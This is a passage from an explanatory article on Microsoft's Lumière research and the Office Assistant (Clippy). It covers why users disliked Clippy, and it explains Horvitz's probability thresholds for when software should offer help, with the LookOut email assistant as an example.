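Horvitz and colleagues built Lumière/Excel to show Microsoft's Office division what the method could do. Their paper describes a working demonstration, but it contains no controlled comparison of users with and without the prototype, and no figure for how often the prototype identified the right need. The Wizard of Oz study provides neither, because human experts gave the advice. Horvitz mentions later usability tests of the Office Assistant but doesn't give their results. The Office division adopted parts of Lumière for Office 97 but left out the competency profile and the probability threshold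 for offering help.

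## What did the Office Assistant keep of Lumière?

The Office Assistant kept Lumière's method for inferring which help topic a person wanted, and the Office division extended it to cover far more features than the Excel prototype had.

The Assistant was an animated character in a small window on top of Word, Excel or another Office program. Users could click it for suggestions or type a question in their own words. The default character was a paperclip named Clippit, which nearly everyone came to call Clippy. Horvitz and colleagues describe how the product differed from their prototype:

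| | Lumière/Excel | Office Assistant in Office 97 |
|---|---|---|
| Range | About 40 problems in Excel | Up to thousands of user goals in each Office application, with shallower models |
| Document and screen | Some information, such as whether the user had selected a chart | Many variables describing the current view and document |
| Evidence from actions | Combinations of events over time, such as a menu search followed by a pause | A small set of fairly simple actions |
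| Older actions | Counted for less as they aged | Dropped from a short queue of recent events |
| The user's competency | Estimated, with a profile saved between sessions | Not considered |
| Typed questions | Combined with evidence from actions | Interpreted from the words alone |
| Unrequested help | Offered when the probability that the user wanted it passed a threshold | No use of that probability; inferred topics available only on request |
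| Display | A plain window that closed if the user ignored it | An animated character |

Forty problems were too few for a help system that had to cover Word and PowerPoint as well as Excel. But the researchers had found it laborious to define even one pattern of behavior, such as "menu surfing", and defining patterns for thousands of goals would have been a huge job. That probably explains much of the simplification, although Horvitz and colleagues don't give the Office team's reasons.

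The simpler model could still be useful. Steven Sinofsky, who led the Office 97 design team, gave an example in Microsoft's *More about learning from the past*, a blog post he wrote while the company was preparing Office 2007. If a user clicked Print, canceled, clicked Print again and then clicked the Assistant, it should suggest help with printing. Three recent commands are enough for that guess, but not for guessing that a user needs help with a chart if they struggled with it and then spent a few minutes correcting figures before clicking the Assistant. Lumière would have given the evidence about the chart less weight over time but might still have used it, whereas a short queue could already have dropped it.

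Office 97 also used less context than Lumière to interpret typed questions. If a user who had been adjusting columns asked how to add a title, Office 97 would have interpreted the question without using the earlier work on the columns.

Even so, the analysis of typed questions was the most mature part of the Assistant. According to Horvitz, Microsoft had already shipped it in Office 95 as the Answer Wizard. Help writers used a special tool to link each topic with the vague terms people might use for it. In the same blog post, Sinofsky recalled helping a woman at a television taping who wanted to send Christmas cards to all her contacts. The Assistant pointed to "mail merge", a name that few people would guess. This anecdote shows the kind of problem the method could solve, but it is little evidence of how often the method worked.

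### What made it appear unasked?

According to a popular account, a Bayesian model caused the Office Assistant's interruptions. Plus Magazine described the paperclip as a program that fed menu searches, pauses and undone actions into a model that continually assessed whether the user needed help. This fairly describes Lumière. Reuters' *Microsoft’s ‘Clippy’ to pitch in for new Office* (2001) also traced Clippy to complex algorithms from Microsoft's research arm that inferred what a user was doing.

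Horvitz contradicts this account. On his project page, he writes that the part of the Assistant based on his group's research worked only when the user engaged it. The Office team added what he calls "a relatively simple rule-based system" to make the character offer tips unprompted. When his group heard of this plan, they worried that the tips would distract people. They hoped that later versions would use Lumière's probabilities to decide when to offer help, and would show it in windows that users didn't have to dismiss.

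Horvitz had a reason to separate his research from an unpopular product, but he was already saying much the same in the year of its launch, when he was still optimistic about its future. In Salon's *Tough Room for the 'Toons* (1997), he explained that the Assistant used Bayesian inference to guess what a question was about from its keywords, while its periodic tips were "essentially randomly generated". The same article suggests that the popular account came from Microsoft's promotion, which promised that the Assistant would monitor what people were doing and suggest help before they asked.

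The researchers' own wording may have added to the confusion. In the abstract of their 1998 paper, they wrote that Lumière prototypes served as the basis for the Office Assistant, but in the version on Horvitz's website, they wrote "components of" the Office Assistant. The narrower wording fits the evidence better.

The best-known interruption was the offer to help with a letter. Sinofsky describes it in *042. Clippy, The F\*cking Clown*, a chapter of his online memoir, Hardcore Software. When a user started a new document, typed "Dear" and a name, and pressed Return, the Assistant appeared and said the user seemed to be writing a letter. Microsoft's *How to Turn Off Some of the Office Assistant Tips*, a support article for Word 97, also says the prompt usually appeared after a salutation.

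A fixed rule is enough to produce this behavior, and Microsoft's documentation for programmers suggests that Word had one. Microsoft's *AutoFormatAsYouTypeAutoLetterWizard Property* describes a setting that made Word start its Letter Wizard, a step-by-step guide to laying out a letter, whenever the user entered a salutation or closing. The setting's name places it among Word's automatic formatting features, and there is no sign that Word calculated whether the user wanted help. The page may describe a later version of Word, so it supports Sinofsky's account but doesn't prove how the 1997 code worked.

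Sinofsky adds that Word had already been advertising the letter feature in a yellow bar across the top of the screen, so the team thought the new prompt would be acceptable. He now calls it "really the mistake". Users who accepted the offer got a complicated wizard with many options, most of which they never used.

The rule was probably good at detecting letters, but it left out Lumière's distinction between having a goal and needing help with it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 98 of every 100 people who type "Dear Ms. Jones" and press Return are writing a letter, and 6 of them would like help. The rule is right about the goal 98 times but makes 94 unwanted offers. Lumière's threshold applied to the probability that the user wanted help, which is 6 percent in this example, so almost any setting would have suppressed the offer. A competency profile could also have recorded that someone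 regularly wrote letters without help.

Many of the Assistant's other appearances involved no guess about the user. The Office team had it deliver ordinary messages, such as asking whether to save a file or reporting that a spelling check had finished. In a comment on Sinofsky's chapter, a former member of the team remembers early versions joining two random phrases, producing lines such as "try this today, don't run with scissors". The animations also responded to inactivity, so a person who stopped typing to think might see the character perk up.

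The record is less clear about an option called "Guess Help topics". According to Better Solutions' *Using the Office Assistant*, it showed topics based on a user's actions before the user asked for help, and users could switch it off. Boulding, in *How can I tame the Office Assistant?*, blamed the most annoying offers on this option combined with tips about using features more effectively. If topics inferred from actions did appear unasked, that conflicts with Horvitz's statement that they were available only on request.

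The accounts can be reconciled if the Assistant prepared its guesses in advance and displayed them when the user clicked it, before the user had typed a question. Or the option's description may belong to a later version. The available documents don't show which explanation is right. They support the claim that the letter prompt came from a simple rule, and none of them shows the product using Lumière's estimate of whether a person would welcome an interruption.

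Sinofsky doesn't accept that using more of the research would have solved the problem, and he was hurt when the Microsoft researcher behind the Bayesian work told *The Economist* that the product had used too little of it. In *Hardcore Software*, he writes that the team had intended to offer contextual suggestions either proactively or on request, and that deciding when to make them was the hardest part to deliver. He says the artificial intelligence "proved inadequate at the time" because Office had too many commands and too many possible decisions at any moment. But he doesn't report a test of Lumière's threshold in Office, so his objection is a judgment about how hard the task was.

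### Why a paperclip with eyes?

By the mid-1990s Office had more commands than most people could find. Customers wrote to Microsoft asking for features that the programs already had. The company had added so many kinds of help, including printed manuals, tutorials, wizards and a tip of the day, that users needed an overview of them. Sinofsky's team noticed that people in offices mostly relied on a nearby "guru", a colleague who had mastered the software, and set out to make Office provide the same kind of help.

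A guru can answer a vaguely worded question and can see where someone has gone wrong. The team meant the Answer Wizard and the analysis of recent actions to supply these two abilities. They also wanted the guru's reassuring presence, so they turned to work on "social interfaces" by Microsoft's consumer division.

Clifford Nass and Byron Reeves of Stanford University had argued that people treat computers, television and new media as if they were real people and places. Karen Fries, who championed social interfaces at Microsoft, wrote a 1994 paper with them and co-led the development of Microsoft Bob. Bob, launched in January 1995, was a set of programs for home users. People clicked on objects in a picture of a house while an animated puppy guided them. Nass and Reeves later advised the Office team too.

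Their thesis gave Microsoft a reason to pay attention to how its software behaved socially, but it didn't show that the software needed an on-screen character. If people already respond to an ordinary computer as they would to a person, a character may add little, and people may judge it as they would a person who interrupts them. Sinofsky went further than the thesis when he told Salon that "people want to treat a computer like other people".

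Bob sold poorly and reviewers ridiculed it. Sinofsky's team concluded that an entire animated environment would not work in Office, so they kept the normal menus and put the character alongside them. They also let users switch the Assistant off, having concluded that people needed this option, which Bob's helpers had lacked. Salon noted that switching it off took some effort. In the memoir, Sinofsky describes the off switch as a difficult decision, made after technically skilled people were hostile to early demonstrations.

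Bill Gates, then head of Microsoft, had doubts from the start. He called the character a "clown" and repeatedly acted out having to click through its advice to make a chart. The programmers named their internal code TFC, for "the f\*cking clown", after his joke.

The researchers who built Lumière disagreed with the Office team about what should make the character speak, but they did not oppose using a character. They had made their own animations of one, and in a 1995 video described in Microsoft's *Demonstration of Lumiere (1995)*, Horvitz discussed using the system's inferences to drive "social user interfaces".

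The team worked hard on the character itself. It began testing in early 1994 and repeated some tests in Japan and Europe. Kevan Atteberry, the illustrator who drew Clippy, recalled more than 250 candidates, according to 9to5Mac's *Creator of Microsoft’s infamous ‘Clippy’ tool talks designing the character*. Preferences varied so much that Microsoft offered a gallery, including a cat, a dog and a plain Office logo. The Japanese edition had its own characters, including a dolphin, because Japan produced nearly a third of Office's profits. Two veteran Disney animators, Frank Thomas and Ollie Johnston, advised the team to treat the character's window as a stage and to give the paperclip a sidekick, perhaps a small eraser. The team had room for only about two dozen animations and left the eraser out.

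### From Office 97 to a Teams sticker

Microsoft released Office 97 in January 1997 and improved the Assistant in the next version. On April 11, 2001, it announced that Office XP would have the Assistant off by default, though users could turn it back on (Microsoft, 2001). Product manager Lisa Gurry said Office XP was so easy to use that Clippy was "no longer necessary, or useful". The company joked about the demotion and gave people who hated Clippy a website where they could complain.

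At the Office XP launch in New York on May 31, Gates and Amazon's Jeff Bezos said goodbye to the character. A photograph caption in *Microsoft Revived and Killed Clippy* (Newcomb, 2019) says that Clippy would no longer appear in Office XP, but users could still switch it on. Horvitz's project page lists the Assistant as part of Office 2003 as well. Microsoft removed it in Office 2007. Julie Larson-Green, the executive responsible, called it "polarizing" in Business Insider's *Why Microsoft Office's Clippy had to die*. Some users, especially those who were uneasy with computers, had liked its company, but it could only give prewritten responses.

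Office Watch's *Clippy at 30* (2026) complains that Microsoft still hasn't admitted why the paperclip failed. That is a reasonable criticism of the 2001 announcement, which used the demotion to praise Office XP. It is less fair to Sinofsky, who wrote on Microsoft's blog before the removal that the company had learned from its mistakes and that customers didn't necessarily like "to be clowned around with".

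After the feature was gone, Microsoft still used the character for jokes and nostalgia. In 2011, according to BGR's *What Happened To Clippy?*, Clippy starred in *Ribbon Hero 2*, a game that taught people to use Office. Microsoft revived the character in March 2019 but withdrew it within a day. Fast Company Middle East reported that Clippy also appeared briefly at the event where Microsoft introduced its AI-based version of the Bing search engine.

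In October 2025 Microsoft also introduced a new animated character, Mico, to accompany spoken conversations with Copilot, its AI assistant. *Farewell, Mico* (Bishop, 2026) reported the following August that Microsoft was retiring Mico as a core feature while merging its Copilot apps. According to Punto Informatico's *Microsoft manda in pensione Mico, l'avatar AI di Copilot*, Mico moved to a learning service called Learn Live, and users could still talk to Copilot without it. The same article reported that Clippy still appeared in sticker packs, in Microsoft Teams backgrounds and on an ugly sweater.

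## Why did people dislike the Office Assistant?

The later jokes about Clippy are poor evidence of how many people hated the Office Assistant. People share jokes because they are funny, and many who share these may never have used Office 97. *Intelligent Failures*, a study of 1,148 Clippy memes from five websites, argues that people use the character to criticize today's digital assistants, so some of the mockery isn't really about the paperclip. Fan mail is no better as evidence. In Dice's *Corpse of Microsoft's Clippy Still Offers Valuable Lessons* (2019), Kevan Atteberry, who drew Clippy, mentions receiving fan mail but accepts that plenty of people hated the character.

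*End-user adoption of animated interface agents in everyday work applications* (Serenko, Bontis and Detlor, 2007) reports a survey of 261 students at one North American university who used Office heavily and knew the Assistant. On seven-point scales with a midpoint of 4, the students rated it 3.34 on average for usefulness and 3.32 for enjoyment. Their intention to use it averaged 3.13.

These averages suggest mild disapproval more than hatred. Opinions varied widely. The standard deviation on most of these questions was about 1.7, so a student one standard deviation above the average would have given a score of about 5, which is favorable. Luke Swartz, who interviewed Word users for his undergraduate thesis at Stanford, also found some who thought the Assistant helpful and even entertaining, according to The Harvard Crimson's *What Not to Do With a Paper Clip*.

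Serenko and colleagues did not ask the students about interruptions, repeated offers or irrelevant tips, so their averages can't show what caused the disapproval. Several different faults could have produced the same low scores. The offer to help with a letter can illustrate each of them:

| Explanation | What went wrong | What might have prevented it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong guess | The user was typing a line of dialogue, not a letter | A better model of the user's goal |
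| Bad timing | The user was about to type the first sentence and lost the thread | Waiting for a natural break |
| Repetition | The user had declined the same offer the day before | A record of earlier refusals |
| Help pitched at beginners | The user had already written hundreds of letters | A model of what the user knew |
| Loss of control | The user had not asked for help and couldn't easily stop the offers | Help on request, or an obvious off switch |
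| The character | The user would have accepted the offer in a plain box but disliked the paperclip | A different display |

### Bad advice or uninvited advice?

Serenko and Cocosila (2004), in *An Exploratory Investigation of the Self Serving Biases of Interface Agent Users*, asked 30 students to imagine themselves using the Office Assistant. In two of their four stories, the user is concentrating on a difficult task in Excel when the Assistant appears with a tip about keyboard shortcuts. In one, the user follows the tip and finishes more efficiently. In the other, the user finds the tip complicated, declines it, loses track of the task and has to redo some work. The students named one main cause for each outcome.

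When the tip failed, 52 percent blamed poor assistance, 28 percent blamed an annoying, interrupting or distracting agent, and 20 percent blamed the user's lack of skill. These percentages fit 25 answers, so the first two groups probably contained only 13 and 7 people. When the tip succeeded, 75 percent credited the Assistant.

The quality of the help therefore seems to have mattered more to these students than the interruption. But they could name only one cause, and a student explaining a success had no reason to mention any irritation at the interruption. "Poor assistance" also does not necessarily mean a wrong guess about the user's goal. The tip in the story was too complicated, but nothing suggests that it was for the wrong task.

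In another story, a user asks the Assistant for information and doesn't find it. This time, 56 percent blamed the user's own skills and only 28 percent blamed the Assistant. If these imagined reactions are a fair guide, people often blame themselves when they search for help and fail, but they blame an uninvited helper when its advice goes badly. An interruption therefore has to be more useful than an ordinary help page to be liked as much.

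In *Be Quiet?*, Xiao, Catrambone and Stasko of Georgia Tech tested whether people resent uninvited help even when it is good. They had 49 undergraduates make a series of marked changes to a document in an unfamiliar text editor that had no menus and did not respond to the mouse. Sixteen could look up commands in a printed manual, and 18 could ask questions aloud to a talking face on the screen. The other 15 had the same talking face, but it also made suggestions they hadn't requested.

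As in Lumière's Wizard of Oz study, a hidden person supplied the assistant's knowledge. This person could have the assistant suggest a command only when a student was doing something the long way, such as moving one character at a time to the start of a sentence, or when the next step was obvious, such as pasting after copying. The assistant never suggested a command that the student had already used or asked about, and it never made the same suggestion twice.

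In interviews, 12 of the 15 students who had received suggestions reacted favorably to them. On a nine-point scale, where 1 meant strong agreement and 9 strong disagreement, this group averaged 1.7 for the statement that the suggestions came at the right time. They averaged 6.5 for the statement that the assistant was annoying, the same as the students whose assistant only answered questions.

Yet only 4 of those 18 students liked the idea of an assistant that also made suggestions. Everyone interviewed about Clippy already knew it, and their opinions were "decidedly negative". Xiao and colleagues suspect that memories of Clippy made the students expect suggestions to be annoying.

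The experiment is good evidence that people don't always resent uninvited help. It is weaker evidence that better guesses would have made people like the Office Assistant, because the experiment differed from ordinary use of Clippy in many other ways. The talking face spoke in single sentences, the students were all beginners with the editor, and the task took only about 15 minutes. The students also gave their opinions directly to the experimenter, which may have made them more polite.

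Despite their approval, they didn't do measurably better work. The students who received suggestions took an average of 874 seconds, those who had to ask took 869, and those with the manual took 805. Differences of this size could easily be due to chance.

The same group then made the assistant less competent. Xiao, Stasko and Catrambone (2004), in *An Empirical Study of the Effect of Agent Competence on User Performance*, divided 51 undergraduates among five versions of the experiment. In one version, half the assistant's answers were wrong. In another, its answers were correct but half its suggestions were irrelevant. For example, it might explain how to move down a line to a student who was deleting a line one character at a time.

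On a seven-point scale, students rated the answers of the fully competent assistant 6.4 for usefulness. The rating fell to 4.6 when half the answers were wrong, but only to 6.2 when half the suggestions were irrelevant. The students rated only the answers, so these figures don't measure how annoying the irrelevant suggestions were. They suggest that people can judge an assistant's answers separately from its suggestions, so the Office Assistant's poor tips need not have destroyed users' confidence in its answers to typed questions.

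Even the students who heard wrong answers half the time gave a higher usefulness rating than the average of 3.34 in the survey of the actual product. The comparison is rough because the questions and the people were different. The students also had no manual, so answers that were right half the time were still useful to them, whereas an Office user could look through the menus or ask a colleague.

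Xiao and colleagues also describe an experiment by Mackay, who compared relevant suggestions with random ones and found that people learned the same number of a text editor's commands either way. Relevance may still matter, because some of the random suggestions could have been relevant by chance. Mackay was also measuring what people learned, and people can learn a command from a message they didn't want.

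Other programs have volunteered help successfully. COACH, a program for people learning Lisp, kept a model of what each learner knew and used it to decide when to give advice. According to *Be Quiet?*, learners who received this advice wrote five times as many functions as those who used COACH without it, and felt more comfortable with the language. *Need Help?* (2024) reports a randomized experiment that found significant benefits from a chat assistant that offered programmers suggestions as they worked. COACH had an easier job than the Office Assistant in one respect, because its users wanted to learn Lisp. Advice about Lisp was part of their task, whereas someone writing a letter in Word usually wants to finish it.

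### What an interruption costs

A relevant offer can still come at a bad time. Half of Serenko and Cocosila's respondents said they had been in situations like those in the stories, and they rated the failed tip as the most important of the four. But the tip in that story was both complicated and distracting, so their answers don't show which of the two mattered to them.

In *Be Quiet?*, students who were interrupted with suggestions got help 13.6 times on average, compared with 8.6 times for those who had to ask, but took only five seconds longer to finish. However, each printed page called for a single small change, so the students seldom had a long train of thought to lose. Someone drafting a difficult paragraph or checking a formula may need much longer to recover from an interruption, especially if the advice leads them to try a feature they don't need, as it did in Lumière's Wizard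 of Oz study.

A better model of the user's goal could have solved only part of this problem. Knowing that someone is writing a letter doesn't show whether they have just finished a thought or are still in the middle of one, and a pause can mean either. The assistant in *Need Help?* first prepares suggestions from the programmer's code and messages, then separately determines whether it is a good time to show them.

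Repetition was a separate problem, and better guesses could have made it worse, because a program that recognized every letter could offer help with every one. To stop, it would need to remember that the user had declined and take the refusal as a sign that they might not want help with later letters either. In the experiments at Georgia Tech, the competent assistant made each suggestion at most once, so participants' favorable reactions to it aren't evidence that they would like one that repeated itself.

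The character's appeal may also have worn off. According to the careers website Ladders, Swartz drew on earlier research which found that people think a humanlike interface is cute the first time they see it but an annoying distraction by the third. That could explain why Clippy did well in Microsoft's tests, since a focus group can measure a first impression but an office worker might see the same animations for years. Atteberry told Dice that after six months of focus groups and other tests, Clippy came out as the most trustworthy, engaging and endearing candidate.

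This explanation is plausible but poorly tested. Serenko and colleagues questioned each student once, and the experiments at Georgia Tech lasted a single session. Neither method could show whether the same people liked the Assistant at first and disliked it later.

### Who was the help for?

According to The Harvard Crimson, Swartz thought the Assistant's main fault was its offer to help with letters. The newspaper quoted a Harvard student who said he had "learned how to write letters in grade two". He objected to the program's assumption that he needed help, not to its guess about what he was doing.

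The survey offers some support for the idea that the Assistant suited experienced users badly. Students who were keener to try new technology tended to enjoy the Assistant less, though the correlation was weak (about −0.24). Serenko and colleagues suggest that experienced users didn't want an assistant, or that enthusiasts resented a feature they hadn't chosen. However, the scale measured willingness to try new technology, not skill with Office, so the keener students weren't necessarily more experienced.

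Lumière's competency profile could have spared experts some of the Assistant's offers of help, but it would not have made the Assistant's purpose clear to beginners. Swartz, quoted in *About why people hate Clippy* (Nova, 2009), reports that beginners were at least somewhat confused about what the Assistant was supposed to do, and that they didn't naturally turn to the computer for help but asked other people instead. Beginners who didn't know the Assistant could answer questions needed an introduction to it, even if it guessed their question correctly.

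The studies probably underrepresent beginners, because most participants were university students. Some users who were uneasy with computers reportedly liked the Assistant's company, and Xiao and colleagues acknowledged that novices or elderly people might react differently from the undergraduates they studied. A survey of Office users in general might therefore have found more approval than Serenko and colleagues did, or a lot of the confusion that Swartz described.

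### Control, and the feeling of being watched

A person can need help without wanting it. *Making Agents Less Annoying* draws this distinction and criticizes the Office Assistant for having no sense of social distance. When a user dismissed the Assistant, it performed a somersault for half a minute before leaving, which a human helper would not do. Guessing the user's task more accurately would not have made it leave any sooner.

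Swartz concluded that an on-screen assistant should leave users feeling in control and follow human rules of etiquette, and that Clippy did neither. Some comments that Xiao and colleagues collected fit this conclusion. One student said, "I make it go away", and another compared it to a stalker.

The comparison with a stalker has some experimental support. According to *Be Quiet?*, Rickenberg and Reeves found in 2000 that people working with an animated character that monitored them were more anxious and made more mistakes than people whose character ignored them. The effect depended on the user's personality. The finding complicates efforts to fix an assistant with better inference, since a program usually has to observe more of what people do to guess their goals more accurately. But a program can record menu clicks without showing a character that appears to watch the user, so a designer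 could reduce the feeling of being watched without collecting less data.

Users also blamed the Assistant for things it hadn't done. Swartz found that even relatively experienced users attributed automatic formatting to it, although Word's formatting feature followed its own rules and could change text whether or not the paperclip was on the screen. In the passage that Nova quotes, Swartz suggests that people were so used to software acting only on command that they attributed any independent action to the character. If so, some of the hostility to the Assistant was a reaction to other parts of Word, and a better model of the user in the Assistant could not have removed it.

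Giving people a choice of help may be a better remedy. In the experiment on the assistant's competence, one group could consult either the talking assistant or a help screen. According to Xiao and colleagues, having this choice improved people's performance, though this group also had an extra source of information. Mackay thought designers should worry less about making an assistant intelligent and let users turn its uninvited suggestions on and off. Office users could turn the Assistant off, but only if they could find the switch.

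In slides about the competence experiment, Xiao and colleagues quote an Office user who hated Clippy because it slowed everything down, gave bad advice and was hard to get rid of. Better inference might have improved the advice, but to address the other two complaints, Microsoft would have had to make the program faster and the character easier to dismiss.

### How much was the paperclip's fault?

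In *Hardcore Software*, Steven Sinofsky writes that as soon as his team had an animated Assistant, they expected any controversy to come from the character rather than the help it gave. Users could choose a different character and still get the same help, which allows a crude test of this idea. Four of the students in *Be Quiet?* softened their criticism of the Assistant by saying that they preferred the cat or the dog. This suggests that the character made some difference, but four comments are too few to show how much.

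Experiments with other characters give mixed results. *Anthropomorphic Agents as a UI Paradigm* varied the task and whether an assistant looked lifelike or like an icon. In their later report, Xiao and colleagues say that appearance didn't affect performance on simple tasks, but people felt more comfortable talking to a lifelike assistant. In *Animated Character Likeability Revisited*, people got information about music videos on interactive television from an animated character and from text over the picture. Their emotional reactions were more favorable with the character. *Be Quiet?* cites a study finding that Herman the Bug, an animated tutor that advised students as they designed plants, could improve their learning and motivation.

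By contrast, Green's *Study Investigates Why We Hate Digital Assistants Like Clippy* describes research on several hundred people, which found that they disliked help from humanlike digital assistants. None of these results directly concerns Clippy, and the settings differ in ways that probably matter. A cartoon is more likely to seem out of place beside a company's accounts than beside music videos.

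A general dislike of cartoons doesn't explain much. In the survey, students who liked animated films enjoyed the Assistant slightly more, but that preference and enthusiasm for new technology together accounted for only about 8 percent of the variation in enjoyment. By contrast, usefulness and enjoyment together accounted for 76 percent of the variation in students' intention to use the Assistant.

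Students who found the Assistant enjoyable also tended to find it useful. Serenko and colleagues modeled enjoyment as a cause of perceived usefulness, but a survey taken at one time can't establish the direction of causation. People may tire of a character because it never helps, or they may stop noticing good advice once they dislike the character giving it.

Swartz's *Why People Hate the Paperclip* combined interviews with an experiment and found that a character's appearance, its behavior and the labels people attached to it could affect how they responded. In a passage that Ladders quotes, Swartz also argued that a humanlike interface leads users to expect more than the program can do and leaves them disappointed. If he was right, the Assistant's character can't be judged entirely separately from its guesses about what users wanted. Microsoft could have narrowed the gap between expectation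 and ability by improving the help or, much more easily in 1997, by presenting it more modestly.

Researchers could have tested how much of the dislike was due to the character by showing some Word users the letter prompt from the paperclip and others the same prompt in Word's earlier yellow bar. If both groups had found the prompt equally annoying, the paperclip would not have been the main problem.

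### What better inference could have fixed

The evidence suggests that shallow inference caused the irrelevant tips. Horvitz described the Assistant's periodic tips as essentially random, and the students in *Be Quiet?* welcomed uninvited suggestions that closely matched what they were doing. Tips based on a good estimate of the user's goal would probably have annoyed fewer people, though designers would still have had to decide when and how often to show them.

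The letter prompt is harder to classify, because its rule usually identified the user's goal correctly but didn't account for whether the user wanted help. The prompt was also a failure of inference if inferring intent includes estimating whether help is wanted, but if it means only working out the task, the mistake was the decision to interrupt.

Better inference would not have fixed the long animations, the hard-to-find off switch, or the automatic formatting that people wrongly blamed on the paperclip. It is unknown how much of the dislike came from these faults. Serenko and colleagues measured opinions of the actual product but not the reasons for them. The Georgia Tech experiments replaced it with an assistant that differed in advice, timing and appearance all at once.

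## When is a guess good enough to act on?

Even with a better model of the user, Microsoft would still have had to decide how sure the Office Assistant should be before it appeared. In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), Horvitz proposed a rule for such decisions. "Mixed-initiative" means that either the person or the program can take the next step.

The program can act or do nothing, and the user either has the inferred goal or doesn't, so there are four possible outcomes. Horvitz gives each a *utility*, a number for how good it is for the user. The rule is easier to follow with two differences between these numbers. Let B be how much better off the user is with the right help than with none, and let C be how much worse off the user is with the wrong help than with none. If p is the probability that the user has the goal, acting does more good than harm on average when

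p × B > (1 − p) × C

Rearranged, this gives the threshold for acting:

p > C / (C + B)

Suppose wrong help does four times as much harm as right help does good, so B is 1 and C is 4. The threshold is then 4/5, or 80 percent. At that probability, four of every five guesses are right on average, and their combined benefit of 4 equals the harm from the wrong one.

The claim that DWIM's wrong corrections did no harm amounts to setting C at zero. The threshold then falls to zero, and the program should act on any guess. The `delete *$` story is at the other extreme. If losing a disk of files is a thousand times as bad as retyping a command, a program should be 99.9 percent sure before it deletes them.

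The Office Assistant's offer to help with a letter also does badly by this rule. In the earlier invented example, 6 percent of the people who saw the offer wanted help. At that rate, the offer is worth making only if the benefit of a welcome offer is about 16 times the harm of an unwelcome one.

B and C can change from one moment to the next. Horvitz points out that an unwanted service is worse when someone is concentrating on another task, and less of a nuisance on a large screen, where it covers less of the user's work. If concentration raises C from 4 to 9, the threshold rises from 80 to 90 percent, and a program that is 85 percent sure of the user's goal would no longer be right to help. If a larger screen lowers C to 1, the threshold falls to 50 percent. Being in a hurry can make the right help more valuable, which also lowers the threshold.

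The rule doesn't give values for B and C, which are hard to measure. Horvitz answered that designers or users could also set a threshold directly, as Lumière's users could with a slider. Anyone who does this implicitly weighs B and C against each other. Setting the threshold at 80 percent means treating a wrong interruption as four times as bad as the right help is good, though few users would think of it that way.

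### Rare needs and false alarms

An 80 percent threshold is hard to reach if people rarely want help. To use invented numbers again, suppose a user would welcome help at 5 percent of the moments when a program could offer it. A detector catches 80 percent of those moments, but it also goes off at 10 percent of the others. Over 1,000 moments, the results are:

| | Help wanted | Help not wanted | Total |
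|---|---|---|---|
| All moments | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |
| Moments when the program offers help | 40 | 95 | 135 |

Only 40 of the 135 offers, about 30 percent, are welcome, even though the detector classifies almost 90 percent of the moments correctly. With B at 1 and C at 4, the welcome offers gain 40 and the false alarms lose 380, so the user would be much better off without the detector.

A more sensitive detector would barely help. Even if it caught all 50 moments when the user wanted help, it would still raise 95 false alarms, and only 34 percent of its offers would be welcome. For 80 percent of the offers to be welcome, a detector that catches 40 of the 50 can raise only 10 false alarms. Its false-alarm rate would have to fall from 10 percent to about 1 percent.

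The designer could instead use the same detector only when people are more likely to want help. Suppose programmers want help 40 percent of the time just after their code crashes. If the detector is as accurate at those moments as at others, 1,000 crashes will produce 320 welcome offers and 60 false alarms, so 84 percent of the offers will be welcome.

False alarms can also cause users to miss good advice later. *ProAgentBench* (2026), a benchmark for assistants that monitor a user's screen, describes "alert fatigue", in which people who get too many false alarms start to ignore the assistant or switch it off. Any estimate of the harm from a false alarm should therefore include some of this missed advice.

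### LookOut: acting, asking or waiting

A program that isn't sure enough to act can ask. A question usually gains less than acting on a right guess, because the user has to answer it, but it also does less damage if the guess is wrong. Here are some invented values, all measured against doing nothing:

| | Guess is right | Guess is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Act | +1 | −4 |
| Ask | +0.7 | −0.3 |
| Wait | 0 | 0 |

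Asking is better than waiting once the probability exceeds 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7), or 30 percent. Acting is better than asking only above 92.5 percent, because it gains 0.3 more than asking when the guess is right but loses 3.7 more when the guess is wrong. If the program couldn't ask, it would act above 80 percent. At 80 percent, acting only breaks even, while asking gains 0.5 on average.

DWIM chose between acting and asking mostly according to its mode and the kind of correction. In LookOut, an experimental assistant for Microsoft's email and calendar program Outlook, Horvitz based the choice on a probability. When the user opened a message, LookOut estimated from the text how likely the user was to want to check the calendar or schedule an appointment. It did nothing if the probability was low and asked the user if the probability was somewhat higher. If the probability was high enough, LookOut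 opened the calendar and filled in an appointment for the user to correct and save.

LookOut could also do less when it was unsure of the details. If a message suggested meeting "next week" without naming a day, LookOut could display that week instead of guessing at an appointment. The user still had to choose the day, but didn't have to find the right week in the calendar.

Horvitz treated the timing of an offer as a separate problem. He recorded how long several users spent on a message before they called up the scheduling service themselves. They took longer with longer messages, though the delay leveled off for very long ones. LookOut used this pattern to delay its offer until the user had probably finished reading, and it could also learn an individual's timing. This was a sensible way to measure readiness because the users had chosen the moment. But it depended on knowing the length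 of the message, and most work has no comparable clue to when the user will be ready.

In one mode, an animated character asked the questions aloud. If the user was too busy to answer, the character made an apologetic gesture and disappeared. It stayed longer if LookOut rated the user more likely to want the service or detected the user saying something like "hmm". In another mode, LookOut took no action until the user clicked its icon, but it could put a red check mark on the icon whenever it would otherwise have stepped in. A check mark interrupts the user so little that even a fairly doubtful guess might justify one, though a busy user may not see it.

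Horvitz's group first trained LookOut on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to the calendar. If only a tenth of a person's mail concerns meetings, a program trained on an even split will tend to overestimate the probability that a message does, unless someone corrects for the difference. LookOut continued to learn from which messages led a user to open the calendar, so it might have corrected itself over time. Horvitz gives no figures on how often LookOut guessed right or whether it saved users time.

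Later researchers have kept the idea of a single decision with several possible responses. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, lists staying silent, asking questions, assisting and carrying out the task together as options. It defines proactive service as deciding when a system should take the initiative, and stresses that this doesn't mean acting more often.

### Control or delegation?

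Horvitz's paper begins with a dispute over whether researchers should be building such assistants. Ben Shneiderman of the University of Maryland and Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Laboratory had debated the question at two conferences in 1997. *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997) contains excerpts from those debates.

Shneiderman defended *direct manipulation*, a term he coined in 1982 for interfaces in which people point at what they want, see the effect immediately and can reverse it. He wanted users to understand the display, predict what the system would do, and take responsibility for their decisions. For large collections of information, he proposed showing far more on the screen and letting people narrow it down themselves.

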